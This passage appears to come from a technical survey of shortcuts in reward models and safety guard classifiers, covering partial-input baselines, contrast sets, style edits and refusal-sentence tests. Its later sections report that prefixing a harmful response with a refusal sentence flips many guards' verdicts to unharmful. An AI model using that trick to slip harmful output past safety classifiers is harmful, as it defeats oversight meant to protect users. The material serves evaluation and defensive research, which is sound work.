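A score near chance is also easy to misread, because the dataset may still contain a shortcut that requires both parts of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built versions of SNLI that are trivial to solve with both sentences and impossible with either one alone. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The combination A and B meant entailment, A and F meant contradiction, and A and D meant neutral, with similar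 rules for other letters. Each code word occurred equally often with every label, so neither code word alone helped predict the label, but a model that saw both could determine it without understanding either sentence.

They found a milder version in the real data. A hypothesis-only BERT model got 70.1% on SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy to 74.6%, which means it solved about 15% of the examples it had got wrong from the hypothesis alone. In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". A person couldn't infer much from that noun, but children in the training captions smile at cameras, so the model correctly predicted a contradiction.

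Safety data can easily contain such a combination. NVIDIA's safety data, for instance, include dangerous prompts for which a refusal is the chosen response and harmless prompts for which a needless refusal is the rejected one. Imagine 500 pairs of each kind. A rule that always prefers refusals gets 50%, and so does the prompt alone. Now let $d(x)$ be 1 for a prompt that sounds dangerous and $-1$ for any other, and let $f(y)$ be 1 if a response contains a refusal sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The reward

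$$r(x,y) = w \, d(x) \, f(y)$$

with a positive $w$ ranks all 1,000 pairs correctly, provided that the dangerous prompts sound dangerous and the harmless ones don't. It is still a shortcut. After a request for malware, it gives full marks to a response that apologises and then supplies the code.

Adding harmless prompts is a sensible way to discourage needless refusals, and it will lower the score of a baseline that can only detect refusals. The lower score doesn't prove that the refusal shortcut is gone. A better check is a baseline that combines the prompt with a single yes-or-no feature for refusal, much as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber combined the hypothesis with one noun, although no finite list of baselines can rule out every such combination.

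### Reward gaps under the wrong prompt

These baselines are all new models trained on part of the input, so their results describe the dataset. To learn about a finished reward model, a developer has to change the input to that model. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with QRM-Llama3-8B, an open general-purpose reward model, in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They took pairs from two of its training datasets, replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset, and recomputed the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses. The new differences stayed centred on the original values.

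They attribute this to the loss. Most response pairs occur with only one prompt, so a model can widen the reward gap for each pair without taking the prompt into account. Because the pairs came from the training data, the reward model may also have memorised some of the responses, so the effect could be weaker on new ones.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for reasoning tasks. Removing the problem statement barely changed the reward scores, while altering numbers or disrupting the solution's steps changed them considerably. But a worked solution often restates much of its problem, so the reward models may not have lost much information.

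A reward model may use the prompt even if the gap between two responses' scores stays the same when the prompt changes, because a penalty for answering the wrong question can lower both scores equally. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, the correlation between average reward scores and average human ratings across prompts fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The prompt evidently affected the models' average score for each group of responses.

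*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether the prompt can also change the ranking. It uses sets of four responses in different styles, with a prompt written to suit each response. In an example from its safety portion, a terse definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that did not use the prompt would rank the four responses the same way for every prompt and could not get more than half of the comparisons right. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70%, so it must have used the prompt, though far from perfectly. However, the prompts ask for a style quite explicitly, and following such a request is different from detecting that a prompt makes an answer dangerous.

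### Splitting a reward into two parts

Mao and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much of a gap depends on the prompt. They write the reward as a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part:

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

Many splits would satisfy this equation. They choose the one in which the prompt-related part has no overall favourite, so that across the prompts that could have led to both responses, it prefers each response half the time on average. If $\Delta r(x)$ is the reward model's gap under prompt $x$, the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ is the number that solves

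$$\mathbb{E}_{x \mid y_1, y_2}\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a simple search finds the answer. The "information-theoretic" part of the method is a proof that this choice keeps as much information as possible in the prompt-related preference while making it independent of the prompt-free preference.

Suppose that a pair has two equally likely prompts, with gaps of 6 and 2. The prompt-free gap is 4, because $\sigma(6-4)$ and $\sigma(2-4)$ average to one half. Under the first prompt, 4 of the 6 points are prompt-free and 2 are prompt-related. The prompt-free gap isn't always the average gap. With three equally likely prompts and gaps of 10, 0 and 0, the average is 3.3 but the prompt-free gap is only about 1.1. Mao and colleagues wanted this property because a few prompts with extreme rewards could dominate an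 average.

The method estimates the expectation by sampling prompts from the dataset and giving more weight to those under which a language model would be likely to write the two responses. This complicates its use on safety data. For example, a language model is likely to write bomb-making instructions only when asked for them, so almost all the weight falls on such requests. The gap hardly varies among these requests, so nearly all of it counts as prompt-free, even if the reward model has judged the harm perfectly. A large prompt-free gap therefore does not prove that there is an artifact.

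In their experiments, they built a dataset in which the longer response was chosen in 80% of pairs, and the prompt-free part tracked this planted artifact. During ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly in pairs where the longer response was chosen and shrank in pairs where the shorter one was. They then trained a second model that favoured pairs with small prompt-free gaps and saved the others for later. Its accuracy on the Safety section of RewardBench was 45.1%, compared with 36.4% for ordinary training. Both figures are below chance, so this small model was not a useful judge of safety under either training method.

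In another experiment, they copied half the pairs, reversed the labels, and added an instruction to each copied prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible answer, whichever made the reversed label reasonable. A model that used the prompts could have learned both sets of pairs. But ordinary training lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 52.0% to 46.4%, while their method kept it at 51.6%.

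With 300,000 standard preference pairs and an 8-billion-parameter model, their method raised Safety accuracy from 67% to 81%. But a reward model can improve on that section by judging harm better or by recognising better when to refuse, and the score doesn't separate the two.

Swapping prompts also has a different effect in safety data than in general conversation. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure how well a response fits its prompt by trying to reconstruct the prompt from the response. They warn that a safe refusal may look off-topic next to a harmful answer that directly addresses the request, and they switch off their training signal for pairs where the chosen response seems much further off-topic than the rejected one. Under a wrong prompt, the refusal can be the better fit, because "I can't help with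 that" is a plausible reply to almost any dangerous request, while bomb-making instructions suit very few. A reward model that makes full use of the prompt might therefore prefer the refusal by a wider margin after the swap.

### Reward models trained on truncated responses

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, came closest to running the first-$k$-tokens baseline on real preference data. They cut every response in three general datasets to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of its tokens and trained reward models on the results, starting from a 2-billion-parameter chatbot. These are the accuracies on RewardBench's Safety section:

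| Training data | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 73.8% | 67.6% |
| RLHFlow | 67.3% | 66.2% | 64.4% | 59.9% | 60.8% |

A reward model trained on only the first quarter of each Skywork response scored almost as well on the Safety section as one trained on whole responses, but accuracy on the Chat section fell from 80.7% to 59.8%. This pattern would be expected if safety labels depend mainly on whether a response opens with a refusal. The other two datasets fit this explanation less well, since Safety accuracy fell by about 7 points in each.

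Small differences in the table probably mean little. With the RLHFlow data, accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 59.8% to 83.7% when Qi and colleagues discarded the second half of every response. It seems unlikely that the second halves were that harmful, and training on whole responses may have gone badly for some other reason.

Qi and colleagues describe truncating the training data, not the RewardBench test pairs, so their reward models could still use the rest of a response at test time. The experiment shows that the early tokens contain most of the training signal, but not that a reward model trained on whole responses ignores the later ones. Some of the signal also comes after the first few words. In a separate experiment on four UltraFeedback tasks, average accuracy was 88% with whole responses, 87% with the first 40% and 70.5% with the first 10%.

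The start of a response can be a legitimate predictor of preference, since a good answer often begins with its conclusion and a refusal usually stays a refusal. The exceptions are a safety risk, because a reward model can't learn from the first quarter of a response to penalise malware that appears in the second half.

### Whether models trained on the whole input use it

Hypothesis-only baselines had shown that NLI models could ignore the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models did so. They selected examples that a partial-input or simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and that were therefore likely to contain artifacts. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. For example, one hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her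 ox in a desert". The original premise described a girl walking an ox in a green field. The edited premise described her sitting on the ox as it carried her through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true.

A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI correctly labeled between 76% and 90% of the edited examples for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. A word-counting model given both sentences got 16% right overall, so the edits had not introduced new words that gave away the label. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but don't prove it.

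Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, tested more models and found less reassuring results. They replaced one part of an example with the same part of a random example. They then counted how often a prediction of entailment or contradiction changed, since two unrelated sentences should be labeled "neutral". Models trained on RTE, a small NLI dataset, changed at least 97% of these predictions. Models trained on MultiNLI changed between 47% and 82%, so they often kept their answer after the premise became irrelevant.

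A strong partial-input baseline didn't reliably predict that models trained on the full input would ignore the part withheld from the baseline. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model given only the question scored as high as 98.5%, yet models trained on questions and passages together detected a swapped passage about 98% of the time. Where baselines were weak, models trained on the full input usually used the withheld part.

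Their test works only if the correct answer after random replacement is known. They dropped SNLI because its captions are so alike that the "neutral" label was right for only 70% of the swapped examples they checked. The problem is worse for safety pairs because a harmful recipe stays harmful under another prompt. An unchanged ranking is therefore often correct, but a reward model that only detects apologies would also produce it. To distinguish that model from one that judges safety, the new prompt must change which response is safer, as with the oregano and paracetamol answers, and a random prompt will seldom do that.

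## Contrast sets: changing the harm or the style and nothing else

To test whether a reward model's scores depend on harm, a developer can deliberately change the harm using a contrast set instead of relying on random new prompts. A contrast set is a group of examples made by slightly editing one starting example, usually so that the correct label changes.

The term comes from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. (Matt Gardner later led the work on competency problems as well.) They call the starting example $x$ the pivot. A contrast set $C(x)$ is a sample of inputs $x'$ that lie close to the pivot, each with its own correct label $y'$. They left "close" to expert judgement, since no formula for distance between texts seemed good enough. A model has contrast consistency on a set if its prediction $\hat y$ is right for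 every member:

$$\hat y(x') = y' \quad \text{for all } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

The consistency scores they report also require the model to get the pivot right.

A small edit changes the correct label but leaves the original's artifacts in place, so a model that relies on those artifacts will repeat its old answer and be wrong. An attacker making adversarial examples instead looks for an edit that changes the model's answer but not the correct label. Gardner and colleagues wrote their edits without consulting a model, so that the edits would not reflect the quirks of one system.

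They did this for ten datasets. Three of them show how consistency differs from accuracy:

| Task | Original test set | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether a sentence is true of two photos (NLVR2) | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| What a prepositional phrase modifies | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

Each film review had one edited version with the opposite label. The error rates of 6.2% and 15.8% add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs that failed (22.2%). So nearly every failed pair contained only one error, which means the classifier gave both versions the same label.

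The third task uses sentences like "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard test of whole sentences, but it rarely changed its analysis when the end of the phrase changed.

The edited examples were not much harder for people, so difficulty explains little of the models' decline. Gardner and colleagues tested people who had not written the edits, on four datasets. Human accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.9% on film reviews, and the largest drop on any dataset was 6.8 points. Most edits took one to three minutes to write. A failure on a contrast set shows that the model is wrong near that pivot, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it is right, because nobody can write every possible edit.

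### Four responses to one prompt

A contrast set for safety should independently vary whether the content is harmful and whether the response has a refusal sentence, which gives four responses. For example, a user might write, "Write a text that gets my gran to lend me £200. I want it for concert tickets."

| | No refusal sentence | Refusal sentence first |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | "Hi Gran, could you lend me £200 for concert tickets? I'll pay you back in March." | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Hi Gran, could you lend me £200 for concert tickets? I'll pay you back in March." |
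| **Harmful** | "Hi Gran, could you lend me £200 for dental treatment? I'll pay you back in March." | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Hi Gran, could you lend me £200 for dental treatment? I'll pay you back in March." |

The harm is mild, a lie to get money from a relative. The two responses differ by only two words and have the same length, tone and layout. The harm also depends on the prompt. If the user had wanted the money for dental treatment, the labels would swap, so a reward model that ignores the prompt can't get both versions right.

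A bare refusal would be more natural than a refusal followed by an honest message, but it would be much shorter, so the edit would change the length of the response as well as its harmfulness.

Each harmless response can face each harmful one, which makes four pairs. The refusal reward from the invented set of 1,000 pairs gave $\ln 441$, about 6.1 points, for a refusal sentence and nothing for anything else. It does this:

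| Refusal sentence appears in | Harmless response | Harmful response | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| The harmless response only | 6.1 | 0 | Correct |
| The harmful response only | 0 | 6.1 | Wrong |
| Both | 6.1 | 6.1 | Tie |

The model's accuracy is 50% with ties counted as half right, down from 94% on its training data. Its contrast consistency is zero because a group passes only if all four rankings are correct, and the model always gets the third row wrong.

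Real reward models will also respond to the harm, and then the size of the scores matters as well as the rankings. Imagine one that gives these scores:

| | No refusal sentence | Refusal sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 4 | 5 |
| Harmful | −3 | 2 |

Both harmless responses score higher than both harmful ones, so this group counts as consistent. But the refusal sentence adds only 1 point to the honest message and 5 to the lie, which makes up for most of the 7-point penalty for lying. On a prompt where the harm lowers the score by only 3 points, the same sentence could give the harmful response the highest score. A developer should therefore record all four scores and compare how much the refusal sentence adds in each row.

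### Checking that an edit changes one thing

If an edit to the style accidentally changes the harm as well, a reward model that correctly responds to the harm will appear to be responding to the style. The best protection is to have the harm labeled by people who didn't write the edits and don't know which version they are reading. They should see each response with its prompt but without the other three versions, since the edit is obvious when two versions are side by side. Groups whose labels don't match the intended design should be removed.

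A placebo edit changes the text but leaves the harm and the feature under test unchanged. For a refusal sentence, the placebo could be an irrelevant sentence of about the same length in the same place, like the one about the capital of France that Feng and colleagues used on WildGuard. Suppose the refusal sentence raises the score of a harmful response by 5 points and the placebo raises it by 1. Then about 4 points come from the refusal and 1 from having an extra sentence at the front. Using several placebos is better than using one, because any single placebo may have an effect of its own.

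An ordinary reward model gives the same text the same score each time, so one call per version is enough. Language-model judges and generative reward models can give different verdicts on identical input. If a judge labels a response harmful 70% of the time, two calls on the same text will give different verdicts with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$, or 42%. With one call before an edit and one after, the verdict would therefore flip 42% of the time even if the edit had no effect. Experimenters should instead make several calls on each version and compare the shares of harmful verdicts. They should alternate the calls between versions, in case the company hosting the judge changes something partway through.

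Adding a fixed sentence takes one line of code. Making a response vaguer or more formal usually takes a language model, which leaves traces of its own style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, deal with this through a protocol called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). A language model rewrites the original response $R$ to add the feature, giving $R'$. It then rewrites again to produce a new version without the feature, $R''$, and the experimenter compares $R'$ with $R''$ instead of with $R$. If the feature is worth $a$ points and the rewriter's style $b$ points, then

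$$r(R') - r(R) = a + b, \qquad r(R') - r(R'') = (a + b) - b = a$$

This works if the rewriter's style affects the reward by the same amount after two rewrites as after one, which is plausible but not certain. An aligned model may also leave out some of the dangerous detail when it rewrites harmful text. In that case, $b$ would include a real change in harm, detectable only from the human labels.

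### The three-level audit

In October 2026, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, published an audit that uses placebo edits and repeated calls. It covers guards for AI agents, which read an action that an agent is about to take, such as sending an email, and decide whether to block it. It did not test reward models. They divide the evidence into three levels:

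| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| Label predictability | Can a crude rule based on the cue predict the benchmark's labels? |
| Association | Does the guard block more often when the cue is present? |
| Paired sensitivity | Does the guard's decision change when only the cue changes? |

For a guard with random outputs, they measure the last of these as the average change in the probability of blocking. If $g(x) = 1$ means that the guard blocks step $x$, and $T(x_i)$ is the edited version of step $x_i$, this is

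$$\Delta_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\Pr[g(T(x_i)) = 1] - \Pr[g(x_i) = 1]\Big\}$$

Some of the data came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outside content, such as an email, may contain an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo puts those instructions between "INFORMATION" tags. All 352 unsafe steps in the data have this tag in their history, and so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that flagged steps with both the tag and a tool name starting with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete", caught 97% of the unsafe steps, with an F1 of 0.80.

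A lookup table that gave each tool its most common label did better, with an F1 of 0.90. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger held out a whole domain, such as banking, its F1 fell to 0.50, because only 17% of the steps used a tool that also appeared in the other domains.

In AgentHarm, which includes requests for harmful tasks, 72% of the steps are unsafe, so calling every step unsafe earns an F1 of 0.84. Harmful interactions are also longer, with 7.3 steps on average against 1.7 for benign ones, so they dominate a score that counts every step equally. TS-Guard, an open guard for tool use, has an F1 of 0.90 when every step counts equally but 0.72 when every interaction does, since F1 depends heavily on the share of examples that are unsafe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe steps, rises slightly with the same change, from 0.75 to 0.78.

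AgentHarm also contains something close to ready-made contrast sets. In 16 groups of steps, the agent called the same tool with the same arguments, but the label differed with the context. TS-Guard gave the unsafe steps an average risk score of 0.92 and the safe ones 0.41, and the safe steps did not score higher in any group. Its scores therefore didn't depend only on the tool's name. However, nobody had edited the contexts to match, so they may have differed in many ways besides risk.

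The paired edits used 64 AgentDojo steps, half of them safe. One edit changed the tag to read "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT", another replaced tool names with meaningless strings, and the placebo changed only the spacing of the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna judged every version three times, with the versions interleaved.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Safe steps with the tag that the guard blocked | 74.5% | 11.2% |
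| Safe steps without the tag that it blocked | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Effect of the new tag on blocking | −8.3 points | 0.0 |
| Effect of meaningless tool names | +11.5 points | +1.0 |

For Haiku, the placebo lowered blocking by 1.6 points. After subtracting that change, the new tag lowered blocking by 6.8 points and the meaningless tool names raised it by 13.0. Chance would not easily explain either effect. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the edits changed its decisions only on safe steps. Its accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.8% with the new tag and fell to 62.0% with the meaningless tool names.

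The 8-point effect can't be compared directly with the 74-point gap between tagged and untagged steps, because they measure different things. The edit replaced one tag with another that was, if anything, more explicit about the danger, so it tested the tag's wording and not how much of the 74 points came from having a tag at all. No blind labellers checked the edits, and a guard might reasonably treat a tool with a meaningless name as riskier.

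Luna's results are the more useful warning against stopping at the second level. Luna blocked tagged safe steps 10.5 points more often than untagged ones, but changing the tag had no measurable effect. TS-Guard, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran in a compressed form with deterministic outputs, changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps.

### RM-Bench's style variants

RM-Bench uses style edits to test reward models themselves. For each prompt, GPT-4o produced three versions of both the chosen and the rejected response: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every chosen version with every rejected one gives nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues call the three in which the chosen response is more elaborate "easy", the three in which the styles match "normal", and the three in which the rejected response is more elaborate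 "hard".

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score of nearly 40 models tested in 2024. On general chat, where the rejected responses contain factual errors, it got 94.7% of the easy comparisons right, 80.0% of the normal ones and 33.9% of the hard ones. In the hard comparisons, it chose the more elaborate wrong answer about two times in three.

The 284 harmful prompts form a "should-refuse" set, and the 157 that only sound dangerous form a "should-respond" set. These are the accuracies of four contrasting models, in percent:

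| Model | Should-respond: easy / normal / hard | Should-refuse: easy / normal / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 / 93.4 / 89.6 | 98.9 / 98.8 / 97.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 / 79.6 / 49.0 | 99.2 / 97.8 / 92.3 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 89.6 / 76.9 / 31.4 | 87.1 / 45.5 / 8.3 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 40.1 / 38.2 / 37.2 | 76.9 / 99.1 / 99.7 |

Style hardly affected Skywork here, but the Tulu model ranked the harmful answer first in 92% of the hard should-refuse comparisons, so it usually ranked a longer or better formatted response first regardless of content. InternLM2 did well on harmful requests but scored close to chance when an elaborate refusal was compared with a plainer helpful answer.

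StableLM, a chat model whose own probabilities served as the reward, got 99.1% of the normal should-refuse comparisons right but only 38.2% of the normal should-respond ones. A preference for refusals would produce this pattern, since a rule that always prefers the refusal would score 100% on should-refuse and 0% on should-respond. The overall safety score is the average of the two sets, so a developer who saw only StableLM's 65.2% would not know how much the two scores differed.

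High scores on both sets still don't show that a reward model detects harm. The combined shortcut $w \, d(x) \, f(y)$ rewards refusals after dangerous prompts and penalises them after others. It could do very well because no harmful response in either set starts with a refusal. The should-refuse set contains only one of the four rows in the two-by-two table, the one that the refusal reward gets right.

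The style edits may also have changed the harm. Across both safety sets, rejected responses average 29 tokens in the short version and 438 in the Markdown version. In an example about getting past a bank's security, the shortest response is a one-sentence summary and the longest is a list of steps. The hard should-refuse comparisons therefore compare a refusal with the most detailed harmful answer, which should be easier for a reward model that measures harm. Part of Skywork's stability could come from the added harm offsetting the effect of the added polish.

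Scores have risen since 2024, but not on safety. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model that first lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.

| | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
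| RightDiff-Qwen3-8B (November 2026) | 73.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 92.4 | 76.1 |

The highest safety score among the 15 other systems in Chen and colleagues' comparison is 92.6, also below the score for Skywork, which they didn't include. They didn't report the two safety sets separately, so it is unclear whether the newer models lose points by accepting harmful answers or by preferring needless refusals.

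### Flattery, Fluff, and Fog

RM-Bench sets style against a known error. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead made pairs meant to differ only in style, then asked people which response they preferred. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. None of these concerned harm or refusals. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, and three language-model judges.

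They report two measures. Skew is how often a system prefers the response with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often its choice conflicts with the majority of three human raters. A system can have the same skew as the raters and still be miscalibrated. For example, if a reward model and the raters each prefer the flattering response in half of the pairs, but their choices are unrelated, they disagree on half of the pairs.

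Without the human votes, the systems' preference for lists would look like a severe bias. The systems preferred the response with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it nearly as often, and the reward models' choices differed from people's in only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's in more than 50% of pairs, which is worse than chance. People preferred the flattering response in about 50% of pairs, and the reward models did about as often, while the judges preferred it in roughly 75% to 85%.

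The training data may explain part of this preference. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a much weaker preference than the reward models showed. Across the five features, the edited feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models seem to have exaggerated slight patterns in their data, though some of the preference may come from the base models.

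These conflict rates are probably a little too high. Raters could call a pair a tie, but the formula counts a pair as a vote against the edited response unless a majority preferred it. A reward model almost always scores one response higher, so it can be marked wrong on pairs where raters saw no difference. A vague answer also contains less information, so vagueness isn't purely a matter of style.

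### Rankings that survived a paraphrase

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet a particular user's needs and another to avoid meeting them. Because the instructions for the two differed, Ma and colleagues checked whether the responses also differed in style. Classifiers given only function words such as "the" and "of", or only measurements such as sentence length and punctuation, picked out the chosen response 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style can't reliably separate the responses, but it is well above chance.

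They then had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrase every response, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and sentence structure. Six ordinary reward models ranked the paraphrased pairs almost as accurately as the originals. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.8.

Average accuracy can stay the same even when individual rankings change. If paraphrasing had made 300 correct rankings wrong and 300 wrong ones correct, more than a fifth of the rankings would have flipped with no change in accuracy. The number of flips would be more informative, but Ma and colleagues don't report it.

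The uncertainty in the starting scores is also larger than the effect of paraphrasing. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model has an accuracy of 62.0% before paraphrasing in this check, but its scores in the main results average 68.5%. It is unclear whether the paraphrases removed the stylistic differences. The chosen and rejected responses shared fewer words after paraphrasing, which shows that the wording changed but doesn't show that their styles became more alike.

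### Why style flips some rankings and not others

In an example from RM-Bench, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66, so the longer false sentence scored higher than the correct one.

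On most safety pairs, one response refuses and the other complies, so the gap between them is presumably much larger and the same 0.19 points would not change the ranking. Skywork's figures fit this explanation, since style overturned many of its rankings on subtle factual errors but few on refusals. The Tulu model was different because it had apparently learned little about refusals from its training data, so style could overturn its rankings more easily.

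Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove any difference in content between the paired responses. When the content is the same, even a weak preference for a style decides the ranking. A reward model that gave every list 0.01 extra points and otherwise scored the responses equally would prefer the list in every pair, a skew of 100%. A high skew therefore shows that a preference is widespread, but not that it is strong enough to make a harmful response outscore a harmless one. The score gaps would measure that strength better than the percentages do.

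Paraphrasing changes both responses at once. If the new wording adds the same amount to each score, the ranking can't change, however strongly wording affects the scores. The equivalent in the two-by-two table is adding a refusal sentence to both responses, which shows the reward for refusing less clearly than adding it to the harmful response alone.

Ma and colleagues' paraphrase check would also miss a reward model that relies on detecting refusals in general. Such a model would give "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and a paraphrase like "Apologies, but I'm unable to assist" about the same score. A pair in which only the harmful response contains the refusal sentence would show whether the model relies on this shortcut. RM-Bench, the counterfactual pairs and the paraphrase check don't include such a pair, and most of the experiments that do tested guard classifiers or language-model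 judges.

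## Measured reliance on refusals, apologies and keywords

The most direct measurements of the refusal shortcut come from guard classifiers. In August 2026, Feng and colleagues tested eight other guards in the same way as WildGuard. Other researchers have run similar tests on language-model judges. There is less evidence on reward models, and it is less direct.

### Refusals in two guard datasets

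Besides WildGuardMix, Feng and colleagues counted the labels in GR-Train, the training data for the GuardReasoner guards, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The counts cover responses to harmful prompts only:

| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
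| No refusal, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

Labeling every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would match 89% of these labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. In WildGuardMix, the only errors would be harmless responses that don't refuse. A guard could therefore get all of these WildGuardMix labels right by labeling every refusal unharmful regardless of its content and judging only the other responses by what they say. In GR-Train, only 114 examples would correct this shortcut.

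### Flip rates in nine guards

All nine guards judged the same 282 harmful responses from WildGuard's test set. The table gives the share for which at least one of the three refusal sentences, or one of the three control sentences, changed a "harmful" verdict to "unharmful":

| Guard | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
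| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not public | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not public | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Not public | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Not public | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

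WildGuard's figure is too low in one way, because it is a share of all the harmful responses, and WildGuard missed a third of those even without an added sentence. Of the responses it had caught, 56% got past it with at least one of the refusal sentences. But the table also counts the best of three attempts, which raises the figure. Single sentences flipped between 20% and 38% of responses.

WildGuard seems to respond to the meaning of a refusal more than to any one word. Fragments of a refusal changed fewer verdicts than whole sentences did, sometimes under 5%, and a fragment that expressed no refusal changed none. An audit like UNMASK's, which searches for particular strings, might therefore find only part of the cue.

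Five of the guards also label each response as a refusal or not, and some of their verdicts flipped because the guard misclassified the response as a real refusal. When a refusal sentence flipped WildGuard's verdict on harm, it also flipped the refusal label 62% of the time, compared with only 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B. In the remaining cases, the guard still classified the response as complying with a harmful request but labeled it unharmful.

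### Whether the training data caused the reliance

The differences between the guards fit the idea that training data affected how much they rely on refusals. For the three guards trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train, refusal sentences flipped at least 10 points more verdicts than control sentences. For the two Aegis2 guards, the difference was at most 1.4 points. Aegis2 includes 5,200 extra safe responses written by a Gemma model, and many of these responses offer an alternative, explain the harm or redirect the conversation.

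But the guards also differ in size, labelling rules and whether they reason before answering, and size may matter as much as data. In the Llama Guard 3 family, the difference between refusal and control sentences is 13.5 points for the 1B model and 2.1 for the 8B model. The 11-point gap between these two models is slightly larger than the gap between GuardReasoner 8B and either Aegis2 guard. The two GuardReasoner models share training data, and the smaller one is again more vulnerable.

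It is also unclear why the extra Aegis2 responses would help. They weaken the link between not refusing and being harmful, but they don't add harmful responses that contain a refusal, so a refusal could predict the "safe" label as well as before. Perhaps a guard trained on many harmless responses without refusals has to learn more about content in general. Feng and colleagues give no label counts for Aegis2 that would help test this.

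A proper test would be to train one base model on two versions of WildGuardMix, identical except that one includes harmful responses with refusals in them. Feng and colleagues did not retrain any guard, so the comparison between guards is only suggestive. WildGuard has the highest flip rate and its training set contains no counterexamples, so the data are still the most likely explanation for its result.

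### Removing the components behind the shortcut

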